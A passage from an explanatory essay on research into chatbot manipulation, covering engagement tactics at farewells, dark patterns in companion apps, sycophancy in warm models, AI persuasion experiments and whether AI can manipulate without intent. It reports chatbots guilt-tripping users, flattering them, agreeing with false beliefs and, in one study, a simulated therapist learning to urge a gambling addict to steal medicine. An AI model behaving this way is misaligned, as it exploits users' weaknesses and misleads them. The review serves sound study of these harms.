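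Participants also rated how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity explained why the hint worked. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after each of the five replies, but it did not make them stay longer, probably because they wrote a short retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. Guilt might matter more with a companion someone has known for months, but a 15-minute chat can't test that.

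The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote at least one more message. In about three-quarters, participants repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and some offered to come back later or told the chatbot to take care of itself. One who had received the plea wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

Another experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the hint after five or fifteen minutes of conversation and found that it worked equally well at both points. People who received the hint were more curious than those who received a neutral goodbye, but they didn't expect more enjoyment from continuing.

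These results make it possible to estimate what a company would see if its chatbot picked up this habit. Suppose a team tests a warmer character that, as an unplanned side effect, answers farewells by hinting that it has more to say. If 12% of conversations include a farewell and the hint adds about 3.4 messages to each, the average conversation grows by 0.4 messages, or 2% if conversations normally run to 20 user messages. Chai's live tests measured conversation length with an uncertainty of about 1.3%, so a somewhat larger test could detect the change. The team would see a small improvement, probably credit it to the character's warmth, and release the character.

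### Do users punish manipulation?

A company that manipulates its users risks losing them, which ought to discourage manipulation. The final column of the table gives some evidence of this risk. People who read the plea or the arm-grabbing reply were much more likely to say they would quit the app. They were also more inclined to warn others about it and to think the company should be liable.

The hint had none of these drawbacks. When asked, people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them more inclined to quit. So the tactic that was best at keeping users carried no measurable penalty for the company. This suggests that market pressure discourages the clumsiest manipulation but not the most effective kind. However, people reported these intentions after reading only one exchange, and a user who gets the same hint every evening, with nothing interesting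 behind it, may well tire of it.

In the audit, the hint made up less than a sixth of the manipulative replies, and the unpopular plea was more common. If companies had carefully tuned their chatbots to keep people from leaving, the hint should have been the most common tactic. Selection for engagement may be too imprecise to find the best tactic for a moment that comes once in a conversation, or many of the replies may come from the characters' personalities and the stories that models learned from.

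Users can penalize a chatbot only for manipulation they notice. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people eleven pairs of chatbot replies, each with one manipulative reply and one neutral one. Participants readily objected to sexual role-play and to chatbots that posed as authorities. They often missed flattery or took it for normal chatbot behavior, and some preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting or entertaining.

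### Streaks, teasers and buttons

Engagement design also covers the parts of a product around the conversation. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the American non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, lists 37 dark patterns that could apply to chatbots. A dark pattern is a design feature that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make, to the provider's benefit. The researchers took the patterns from earlier work on websites, games and social media, and looked for examples in current chatbots. The list shows what companies can do and sometimes have done, but not how common each pattern is.

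Several of the patterns prolong use. Replika, for example, rewards people who log in every day for a week, and they can spend the rewards on clothes or furniture for their companion. ChatGPT sometimes ends an answer with a teaser that offers to reveal more, much like the hint that worked so well in the farewell experiment. Unlike that hint, the teaser can follow any answer, even when the user only wanted a recipe.

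ChatGPT also shows a reminder to take a break after long sessions, but the reminder's design can make it easier to continue. The button for continuing is large and black and labelled "keep chatting", while the option to stop is small, borderless text that reads "This was helpful". OpenAI may simply have followed the common practice of highlighting one button, but the same layout would also do best in a live test that counted messages.

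Companion apps can use the user's relationship with the companion to sell things. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of several such apps, found that Replika shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens and has it respond warmly when the user buys something for it. Apps also sent messages expressing concern when the user had been away. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that users of some companions face limits on how much they can talk, and interprets these limits as a way for companies to start charging for the attachment.

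Joshi and colleagues accept that many of these patterns may emerge from a model's behaviour without any designer intending to deceive. But they point out that the patterns differ between platforms, which suggests that design choices help create the conditions for them. They found no evidence that companies deliberately target people at vulnerable moments. They worry, however, that a system optimised for engagement could start doing this by itself, using what users have confided, much as the chatbots trained on simulated ratings learned to single out exploitable users.

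### Competition for an audience

A company that gives up an effective tactic may lose users to a rival that keeps it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how competitive pressure like this affects language models. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities picked the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the winners. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of the messages.

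The models' stated aim was to win, and their instructions told them to stay truthful. The paper's summary nevertheless pairs modest gains with larger rises in deception and other harmful content. For sales and votes, though, the gain and the rise come from different training runs, so the last column below gives the change in harmful content in the run that produced the gain.

| Competing for | Gain | Rise in harmful content, as paired in the summary | Change in the run that produced the gain |
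|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, 14.0% | 5.7% (from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches) |
| Votes | 4.9% | Disinformation, 22.3% | 26.2% (from 5.08% to 6.41% of statements) |
| | | Populist rhetoric, 12.5% | 8.5% (from 23.02% to 24.97%) |
| Attention | 7.5% | Disinformation, 188.6% | The same (from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts) |
| | | Encouragement of harmful behaviour, 16.3% | The same (from 1.60% to 1.86%) |

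The gains show how many percentage points above an even split a trained model scored against its untrained version. The rises are relative, so the 188.6% rise means that about one post in 21 contained disinformation, up from one in 60. The increase in deceptive marketing in the last column is too small to mean much, because Llama's rate before training varied by more than that between checks.

The pattern also had exceptions. Llama's social media posts became more popular after training but contained less disinformation. El and Zou also repeated the experiments with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of life stories. Deceptive marketing and populist rhetoric still rose on average, but disinformation in the election statements did not, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

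To test whether the gains would carry over to real people, they showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama model and one from the original. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its success rate with the simulated audience.

The experiments only approximate what happens when a company tests chatbots on its users, because the messages were one-way and the selection took place in training. They still support the idea that competing for approval can make a model less honest even when its instructions forbid dishonesty. How much less honest it becomes depends heavily on the model and on what the audience likes.

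### Studies of dependence

If designing for engagement traps people, we would expect some users to become harmfully dependent on chatbots. *Frictionless Love* (2026), a large study of how people use AI companions in different roles, found benefits such as companionship and intimacy, but also signs of behavioural addiction, including deep attachment and damage to relationships with other people. Studies of this kind can't show whether the companions caused the harm or attracted people who were already struggling.

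Randomised experiments can provide better evidence, but their results are less dramatic. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, who randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones made people slightly lonelier but tended to lower their emotional dependence on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence, so people can come to rely too much on a chatbot without treating it as a friend.

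The most widely reported result was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy use may cause loneliness or result from it. OpenAI describes these findings as correlations and adds that people who were prone to attachment, or who saw the AI as a friend, were more likely to report bad effects.

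*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned participants either to talk to Replika every day or to play word games for three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

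This is good evidence against the view that companions are addictive for anyone who tries them. It is weaker evidence about the people at greatest risk, who seek out companions themselves and may use them for years. A trial of 183 people would also probably miss serious harm to one user in a hundred. None of these studies compared a chatbot that uses manipulative tactics with an otherwise identical one that doesn't, so they can't isolate the effects of engagement design.

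### Telling valued use from trapped use

People also come back to products because they like them. De Freitas and some of the same colleagues found in earlier work that AI companions reduce loneliness, and a lonely person who talks to one every night may be getting what they want. A company that ignored usage altogether would have trouble knowing whether its product was any good.

The retirement of GPT-4o shows how hard the two kinds of use are to tell apart. Fortune (2026) reported that users were protesting against OpenAI's plan to withdraw the model on 13 February 2026, partly because they found its replacement cold. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o every day, which Fortune put at about 100,000 people. The usage figures would look the same whether these users were defending something that made their lives better or had grown attached to a model that told them what they wanted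 to hear.

If a user has said goodbye and keeps repeating that they have to go, their continued use is much more suspect than a long conversation that nobody has tried to end. Researchers can also check whether people who stay longer enjoy the conversation more. With the curiosity hint, people stayed several times as long but didn't enjoy it more.

As a better test, a company could ask new users in advance whether they want streaks, teasers and pleas to stay, then compare their answers with how they behave when they have these features. If most people decline a feature that would have kept them online for another half an hour a day, they probably don't value that half-hour. The company would have to ask directly, since few people look through settings.

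Researchers could also randomly assign regular users to a month without their companion and ask them at the end whether they want it back. Those who feel relieved were probably trapped, but those who miss it are harder to classify, because people can miss something whether it was good or bad for them. Researchers could question the same people before the break, during it and some months later, and record whether they were sleeping better or seeing more of their friends. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise calls for studies that follow people over time, with suitable comparison groups, to separate a chatbot's effects from the circumstances that led someone to use it.

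A product that has changed what people want may also have changed how they judge it, so it matters what they said before they started using it. Companies are in the best position to ask. They already assign users at random to different versions and count who returns, and a month later they could ask each group whether they were glad they had spent time on the product.

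## When does persuasion that builds trust become manipulation?

People accept most of what they hear without checking it, because they trust whoever told them. Patients take tablets without reading the clinical trials, and most would be worse off if they insisted on doing so first. A chatbot that has won a user's trust can influence that person simply by making a recommendation, without guilt trips or false deadlines.

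Trust is a willingness to depend on someone even though it might turn out badly. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, distinguishes it from trustworthiness, or deserving trust, and notes that confidence tricksters need trust as much as therapists do. Whether a chatbot manipulates people by building trust therefore depends largely on whether what makes them trust it is related to how reliable it is.

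### How a chatbot wins trust

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) lists six mechanisms by which AI can persuade: trust and rapport, human-like presentation, personalisation, deception, manipulative tactics such as threats, and changes to how choices are laid out. It ranks them by how likely each is to damage a person's reasoning, with deception and manipulative tactics at the top and personalisation at the bottom. It places trust and rapport in the middle because trust makes people more receptive to both good arguments and manipulation.

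Warmth is the most obvious way to build rapport. A chatbot can be polite, praise users, mirror their mood or talk as if it had a relationship with them. People are more inclined to agree to requests from someone they like, and experiments suggest that even a computer's flattery can improve people's opinion of it. Warmth is some evidence of a person's good intentions, but a chatbot's warmth mostly reflects how the developer trained the model to write, and it has no obvious connection with whether the model's facts are right.

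Chatbots also present themselves as human-like, with names, first-person pronouns and claims to feelings. People responded emotionally to human-like programs long before language models. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that turned part of the user's words into its next question. Krook recounts that Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. A human-like chatbot can also mislead users by claiming experience it doesn't have. If it claims to remember the smell of a Paris bakery, the user may take its recommendation as that of someone who has been there.

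Apparent expertise and neutrality are harder to judge. Language models seem expert because they write fluently and confidently on almost any subject, and neutral because they have no obvious personal stake in the answer. Confidence is a useful guide if a model sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong, but training on people's approval can reward a confident tone even then. The operator may also have given a seemingly neutral chatbot a covert goal.

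Agreement can make an adviser seem sensible, and it is evidence that you are right if the adviser reached the same view independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser agrees with you 90% of the time when you are right and 30% of the time when you are wrong. If you started out 50% sure, the adviser's agreement should make you 75% sure. A sycophantic adviser that agrees 90% of the time when you are right and 80% when you are wrong should raise your confidence only to 53%. Users who mistake a sycophantic chatbot for an independent one will become far too sure that they are right.

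A chatbot that remembers personal details can make users feel known. In *Responsible Personalisation*, a paper on robots, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) suggest that people may read personalised behaviour as caring, which builds trust but may also make them easier to influence. Memory does improve some advice. An assistant that remembers a user's nut allergy will suggest safer recipes, but remembering the allergy doesn't improve its advice about pensions.

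The best evidence of reliability is steady helpfulness on small matters. Andriella and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted a robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones, and it is reasonable to trust something that keeps being right. But users count only the mistakes they notice, and a good record with recipes is weak evidence of accuracy on drug doses or in cases where the provider has a reason to steer the answer.

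### Warmer models make more mistakes

Warmth might be harmless if it changed only a model's tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether it changes more than that in five models, including GPT-4o. They had chatbot replies from real conversations with people rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and fine-tuned the models on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the original and warm models questions with known answers.

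The warm models made more mistakes on every type of question.

| Type of question | Rise in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and the original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The paper's summary gives a larger increase, of 10 to 30 points.

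The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think so. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees. The people most likely to want a warm chatbot may therefore get its least reliable answers.

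Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model on one test, and refused harmful requests about as often. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, and the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the mistakes.

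Operators can get a similar effect without training. In the 2025 version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the researchers put the warmth instructions in the system prompts of two models. When users stated wrong beliefs, error rates rose by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in the other, though the effect was less consistent than with fine-tuning.

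Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that models learn the connection from human writing, in which people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting one another. Their definition of warmth included validating language, so it is not very surprising that the warm models agreed more with users. But the definition doesn't explain the extra mistakes on questions where the user had expressed no opinion. It also leaves open whether developers could train a model to be both warm and accurate by choosing examples that contradict people kindly.

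The experiment measured the models' accuracy, not how users responded to them. On its own, it shows that a cue people associate with trustworthiness can accompany lower reliability.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how agreement from AI affects people. They first compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. One set of questions consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

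The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to endorse what the person had done or to question it.

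People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received advice that challenged them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice.

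Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more. They rated its competence 6–8% higher and its integrity 6–9% higher, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own side of the story. In an experiment with invented disputes, the advice had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective.

People's judgements shifted when their actions were endorsed. A friendly, human-like tone made no significant difference to how far they shifted, and neither did telling people that the advice came from a person, even though they trusted supposedly human advice more. Together with Ibrahim and colleagues' results, this suggests that a warm chatbot may be dangerous mainly because it agrees too readily, and less because of its tone.

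We can't know who was at fault in the 800 personal conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as support. They compared endorsement with disapproval, so part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people less sure of themselves.

The researchers measured trust after the advice had taken effect. Their results show that agreement increases trust, but not that the extra trust makes people accept the chatbot's next claim. The idea that a chatbot can build up trust and exploit it later depends on that second step.

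### Are trusting users easier to steer?

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on this step. The researchers asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. They had instructed the chatbot to use a dark pattern at ten points in these conversations, for example by flattering the user before making a suggestion or by describing an expensive hotel more warmly than a cheaper one with better ratings. They recorded how often participants followed the chatbot's lead, and afterwards asked them to what extent they thought it had used such patterns.

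Participants who trusted AI more followed the chatbot's lead more often (a correlation of 0.22) and reported noticing less manipulation (−0.33). These relationships are modest, with trust accounting for about 5% of the variation in how often people followed the chatbot and 11% in how much manipulation they reported noticing.

The direction of causation is also unclear. Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured trust at the end, when people who had noticed nothing wrong had no reason to have become suspicious. Their questionnaire covered attitudes to AI in general, not trust that this chatbot had earned.

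Participants followed 77% of the suggestions that came with flattery and flagged only 4% of those messages as manipulative. But every participant got the flattery, so nobody knows how often they would have followed the same suggestions without it.

The experiment does show that a little doubt at the right time can help. Some participants had an animated dog beside the chat that barked when it detected a dark pattern and invited them to think again. Those who could dismiss this warning without answering it followed 54% of the chatbot's attempts to steer them, compared with 72% among people without a warning, and 13% picked the expensive hotel, compared with 50%. They didn't flag significantly more messages, so people can apparently become more careful without deciding that they are being manipulated.

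### The case for information

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots did not persuade best when they told stories, listened sympathetically and appealed to people's values, which suggests that rapport is not the main source of AI's influence. In its experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again.

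The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience. When the researchers contacted participants from one of the experiments a month later, about 40% of the effect remained.

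Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the factual claims in about 91,000 conversations. Strategies that led models to make more claims tended to be more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions. Producing relevant facts almost instantly may be one of AI's advantages over people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found AI more persuasive.

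The facts were not always true, however, and several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Telling it to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | In a newer GPT-4o, accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | Accurate claims fell by 12.5 points |
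| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open models) | +2.3 | Accurate claims fell by 2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning it on successful persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | Accurate claims rose by 4.9 points |

The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims may occur because a model that tries to produce as many supporting facts as possible runs out of true ones.

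Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, showed that AI can also persuade with accurate information. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

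Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 955 people, in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*. They told some participants that they were talking to a human expert, and varied whether the replies had a human-like tone. Neither made a significant difference, which again suggests that the arguments caused most of the change in belief.

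These experiments are good evidence against the idea that AI persuades mainly by making friends with people, but they don't show that trust is unimportant. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation when told to use information, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants therefore had about 20 seconds to read and check each claim. Most must have taken many of them on trust, probably because the claims sounded specific and well informed.

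So persuasion through information is not always rational persuasion. Costello and colleagues' participants and those who talked to the newer GPT-4o both relied on an apparent expert. The first group's expert was nearly always right, but more than a third of the newer GPT-4o's claims failed the accuracy check.

Participants in all these conversations were also talking to a chatbot they had never talked to before, so the results can't show what happens after six months of nightly chats, when a user may have come to depend on the chatbot emotionally.

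### Does it help to know the user?

Studies disagree on how much personalisation adds to AI's persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models details such as the participant's age, politics and reasons for their opinion, and trained others on personalised conversations. On average, this added only 0.4 points to the models' persuasive effect, and no method added more than one point. But Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages AI tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

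Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have meant different things by personalisation. It also matters whether the personalisation is added to a fixed message or to a conversation. A fixed message can't adapt to its reader unless someone tailors it beforehand, whereas a chatbot can respond to whatever the person says. Costello and colleagues' model, for instance, answered each participant's own reasons for believing the theory. A profile may therefore add little to such a conversation.

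Personalisation is not manipulative in itself, and how a chatbot uses personal details matters more than whether it has them. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of offering someone with a history of burnout good reasons to take a break, but warn that a system could also use the knowledge that someone is anxious to frighten them more effectively. None of these experiments tested whether people trust a chatbot more because it remembers them.

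### Drawing the line

Three tests could separate acceptable ways of winning trust from manipulation:

- **Warrant.** Do the things that made the person trust the adviser also make the adviser reliable on the matter at hand?
- **Objection.** Would the person object if they knew how the adviser had won their trust?
- **Use.** Does the adviser later use that trust for an aim the person doesn't share?

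A doctor might learn to sit down, make eye contact and ask about a patient's family. This manner helps the patient talk openly and follow the treatment. It is poor evidence of medical skill, but the patient also has good reasons for trust, such as the doctor's training and licence. Few patients would object to learning that the doctor had practised the manner, and both doctor and patient want the patient to get well. The doctor therefore passes all three tests. A quack with the same manner fails the warrant test, even if he sincerely believes in his cures.

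A tutor who tells every struggling pupil that they are nearly there is a harder case. The tutor and the pupil both want the pupil to learn, so the tutor is not using the pupil. But the praise does not depend on the quality of the work, so it fails the warrant test as a judgement of that work. A pupil who only needed the courage to try another problem may be grateful, while one who entered an exam because of the praise and failed has good reason to feel misled.

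Suppose an AI companion has listened to someone's troubles every night for months. It then recommends a pair of headphones, and the company that runs it earns a commission. Being a good listener does not make the companion an expert on headphones, so it fails the warrant test. The company wants to make a sale, an aim the user shares only if the headphones suit them. Many users would object if they learned that the friendship was partly a sales channel, though some might accept that the app has to make money.

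The tests can give different results for a shopping assistant that gives honest, accurate advice for a year and then slips in one sponsored product.

| Adviser | Is the trust warranted? | Would the person object to how it was won? | Does it serve an aim they don't share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified doctor with a kind manner | Yes, because of the training | Probably not | No |
| Tutor who praises everyone | Not as a judgement of the work | Some would | No |
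| Companion that earns a commission | No | Many would | Yes |
| Honest shopping assistant that slips in a sponsored product | Yes, until then | No | Yes |

The assistant won trust legitimately, by being right, so only the use test identifies the problem. But the use test does not identify a problem with the sycophantic chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which had nothing to sell. Their users may have wanted the reassurance they got, but they became surer of themselves because of agreement they would have received whether or not they were right.

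The objection test has a different weakness, since a chatbot can influence what its users object to. People in those experiments liked and trusted the chatbot that flattered them. If the researchers had asked whether they minded, many might have said that the chatbot had simply given them fair advice. As with streaks and teasers, asking people beforehand would be more informative.

Applying the warrant test to each claim instead of to the whole relationship resolves most of the disagreement. The shopping assistant's record is good evidence only about recommendations it chose on merit, so the user's trust is unwarranted when a sponsor paid for the recommendation, even though that trust was well founded the day before. Similarly, the tutor's praise is harmless as encouragement but misleading as a forecast of exam results.

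This version of the test also best fits the working definition of manipulation. A user who believes a medical claim because the chatbot was kind is making a weak inference, and a system that relies on this exploits a weakness in the user's reasoning. To count as manipulation, the influence has to work through a cue that has little bearing on whether the claim is true. Being mistaken about a chatbot's reliability is not enough, because people can overestimate a plain, unfriendly search engine too. A hidden commercial aim makes the manipulation worse and gives the company a reason to keep using the cue, but manipulation can occur without one.

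Researchers could test whether a chatbot's warmth wins it unearned trust by giving one group of users a warm chatbot and another a plain one, having both chatbots make the same mixture of true and false claims, and recording which claims users accept. If warmth makes users accept more of the true claims but no more of the false ones, it is helping them to listen. If it makes them accept more of both, the chatbot has not earned the added trust.

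## Can an AI system manipulate if no human intended it?

Williams and colleagues trained a simulated therapist on users' ratings. Nobody told it to encourage a gambling addict to steal medicine, but it learned to give advice like this because some users rated such advice highly. If a human therapist had written the same reply to win a patient's approval, most people would call it manipulation. Many philosophers would hesitate to say the same of the chatbot, because they think manipulating someone requires an intention.

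An AI system can come to exploit people's weaknesses when no human wants it to, at least where some users reward it for doing so. The simulated therapist shows this, and the earlier simulations of recommender systems point the same way. Whether to call this manipulation is a separate, conceptual question. Experiments alone can't settle it, but some of the proposed answers depend on facts about how the system works.

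### The sceptical argument

The case against calling it manipulation has three steps:

1. Manipulating someone requires an intention.
2. AI systems have no intentions.
3. So if the people who made and ran a system had no such intention either, it may have influenced or harmed its users, but nobody manipulated them.

Susser and colleagues support the first step, because their definition of manipulation requires the hidden influence to be intentional. They argue that people who discover the manipulation feel "played" because someone else presumed to decide for them how and why to act.

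Feeling used makes little sense if no one was behind the influence. Gloomy weather might lead someone to book an expensive holiday without realising why. They might regret it, but they would not feel used by the weather. People know that many causes of their choices are hidden and can live with that, but they don't expect another person to be secretly steering them.

Standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) argues that nobody can identify one in many cases where an algorithm chooses what people see, and uses this point against a common criticism of social media. Graff concludes that such influence needs a different moral analysis, not that it is harmless.

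Krook suggests that we could impute an intention to an AI system from its designer's aims, the product's purpose, the user's intention or its foreseeable effects. Replika's app store page, for instance, promises users an emotional connection, so its makers clearly intended people to become attached. But a company can intend attachment without intending its chatbot to guilt-trip users, and if the chatbot does so anyway, the imputed intention doesn't cover that behavior.

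### Does manipulation need an intention?

The first step of the argument is ambiguous, because people can intend to influence someone without intending to manipulate them. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* discusses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Mike thinks New York is dangerous and doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Mike would probably deny manipulating her, because he thinks she ought to feel guilty, but he did intend to change her mind.

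As Carroll and colleagues summarise the philosopher Marcia Baron's view, a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. On this view, a salesperson who wants the commission and will say whatever works is manipulating customers, even if they think they are just being good at their job.

On this view, a company can manipulate its users through a chatbot without wanting to, if it has an aim such as higher ratings and is reckless about how the chatbot achieves it. Recklessness depends on what people know. A company that trained on thumbs-up clicks before anyone understood the risk might only have been unlucky, but one that did so today without checking for feedback gaming would have less of an excuse.

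Oddly, this view makes whether a user was manipulated depend on how careful the developer was. Suppose a developer filters its training data for deception, and the chatbot learns a subtler tactic that the filter misses, as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant did. On this view, nobody manipulated the user, because the developer was not reckless, even though the same message from a careless developer's chatbot would count as manipulation.

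In Klenk's own account, manipulation is careless influence. Manipulators want a particular result and, unlike honest persuaders, don't care whether their method shows the other person the reasons for a belief or action. Mike's guilt trip is careless in this sense because Janice learns nothing from it about how dangerous New York is. Someone who uses good arguments can also be manipulating, if they would have used bad ones just as readily.

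This describes approval training fairly well, since the reward doesn't depend on whether users see good reasons. But a reward is only a number, and we usually call people careless because they could have taken more care, which it isn't clear a chatbot could do. Klenk leaves open whether technologies can be agents of manipulation, but doubts in a footnote that unintentional influence can be manipulation, even when it is covert. So on this account a manipulator doesn't have to intend to hide anything or mislead anyone, but still seems to need some kind of aim.

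### Accounts without a manipulator's intention

Other accounts, including the three families in Robert Noggle's survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, define manipulation by how the influence works. Under these accounts, a chatbot's message could manipulate someone by bypassing their reason, tricking them or pressuring them, whatever caused the chatbot to produce it.

Whether an AI system without beliefs can manipulate depends on the version of the trickery view. In Noggle's version, a manipulator leads people away from what the manipulator takes to be the right beliefs, desires or emotions, which such a system could not do. Barnhill accepts most of this account but replaces the manipulator's standard with what would really be in the person's interest. A chatbot can lead someone away from their interests without having any opinion about what those are.

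Simply removing the intention requirement makes a definition of manipulation too broad. Cardiff University's post *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* gives the example of Daniel, whose sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early days of a past relationship is triggered by another person. The influence bypasses his reasoning, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. According to the post, philosophers can either revise the account so that it covers manipulative algorithms but not Daniel's case, or admit that they don't know what people mean when they say that machines manipulate us. *Manipulative Machines*, by Jessica Pepp and her co-authors, takes the first option and develops a view of manipulation that doesn't require intention.

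One possible revision is to ask why the influence is there. A cuckoo chick's begging call sounds like a whole nest of hungry chicks, and the birds raising it work harder to feed it. The chick has no plan to fool anyone, but cuckoos have this call because of its effect on other birds. Similarly, the simulated therapist gives harmful answers because earlier users approved of such answers. By contrast, whatever upset Daniel was not there because of its effect on him.

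This standard requires only that a behavior was selected for its effects on people, so it can apply to a system without a mind. It would also cover a plea to stay that a company kept because users stayed longer in a live test, even if nobody at the company had read it. The standard can't be the whole definition of manipulation, since good lessons and clear road signs also survive because of their effects on people. To be manipulative, the influence would also have to exploit a weakness in someone's reasoning.

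*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* focuses on the person who is influenced. It distinguishes manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour, which it defines as behaviour explained, in the relevant sense, by an injustice. Because technology can make injustice possible, it can leave people manipulated. Under this definition, an addict who relapses after a chatbot has exploited their dependence might be a victim of manipulation even if there was no manipulator. But applying the definition requires deciding what counts as an injustice, and people disagree about that at least as much as they do about intention.

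### Functional intent

The second step of the sceptical argument is that AI systems have no intentions. That may be true if intentions have to be conscious, but people also use the word in a simpler sense. We can say that a chess program gave up a bishop to trap the opponent's queen. This description helps us predict the program's next moves without implying that it feels anything. A system has this simpler kind of intent, called functional intent, when it selects actions for their effects.

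Carroll and colleagues give a definition of this kind. Under it, we must be able to understand the system as reasoning or planning about an objective. They also describe two attempts to be more exact.

Under Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's definition, a system intends an action, roughly, if it performed the action, could have done something else, and had no alternative with higher expected utility. The expected utility of an action a, written EU(a), is how well a is expected to serve the system's goals, according to the system's own model of the world. The last condition is that EU(a) ≥ EU(b) for every alternative b.

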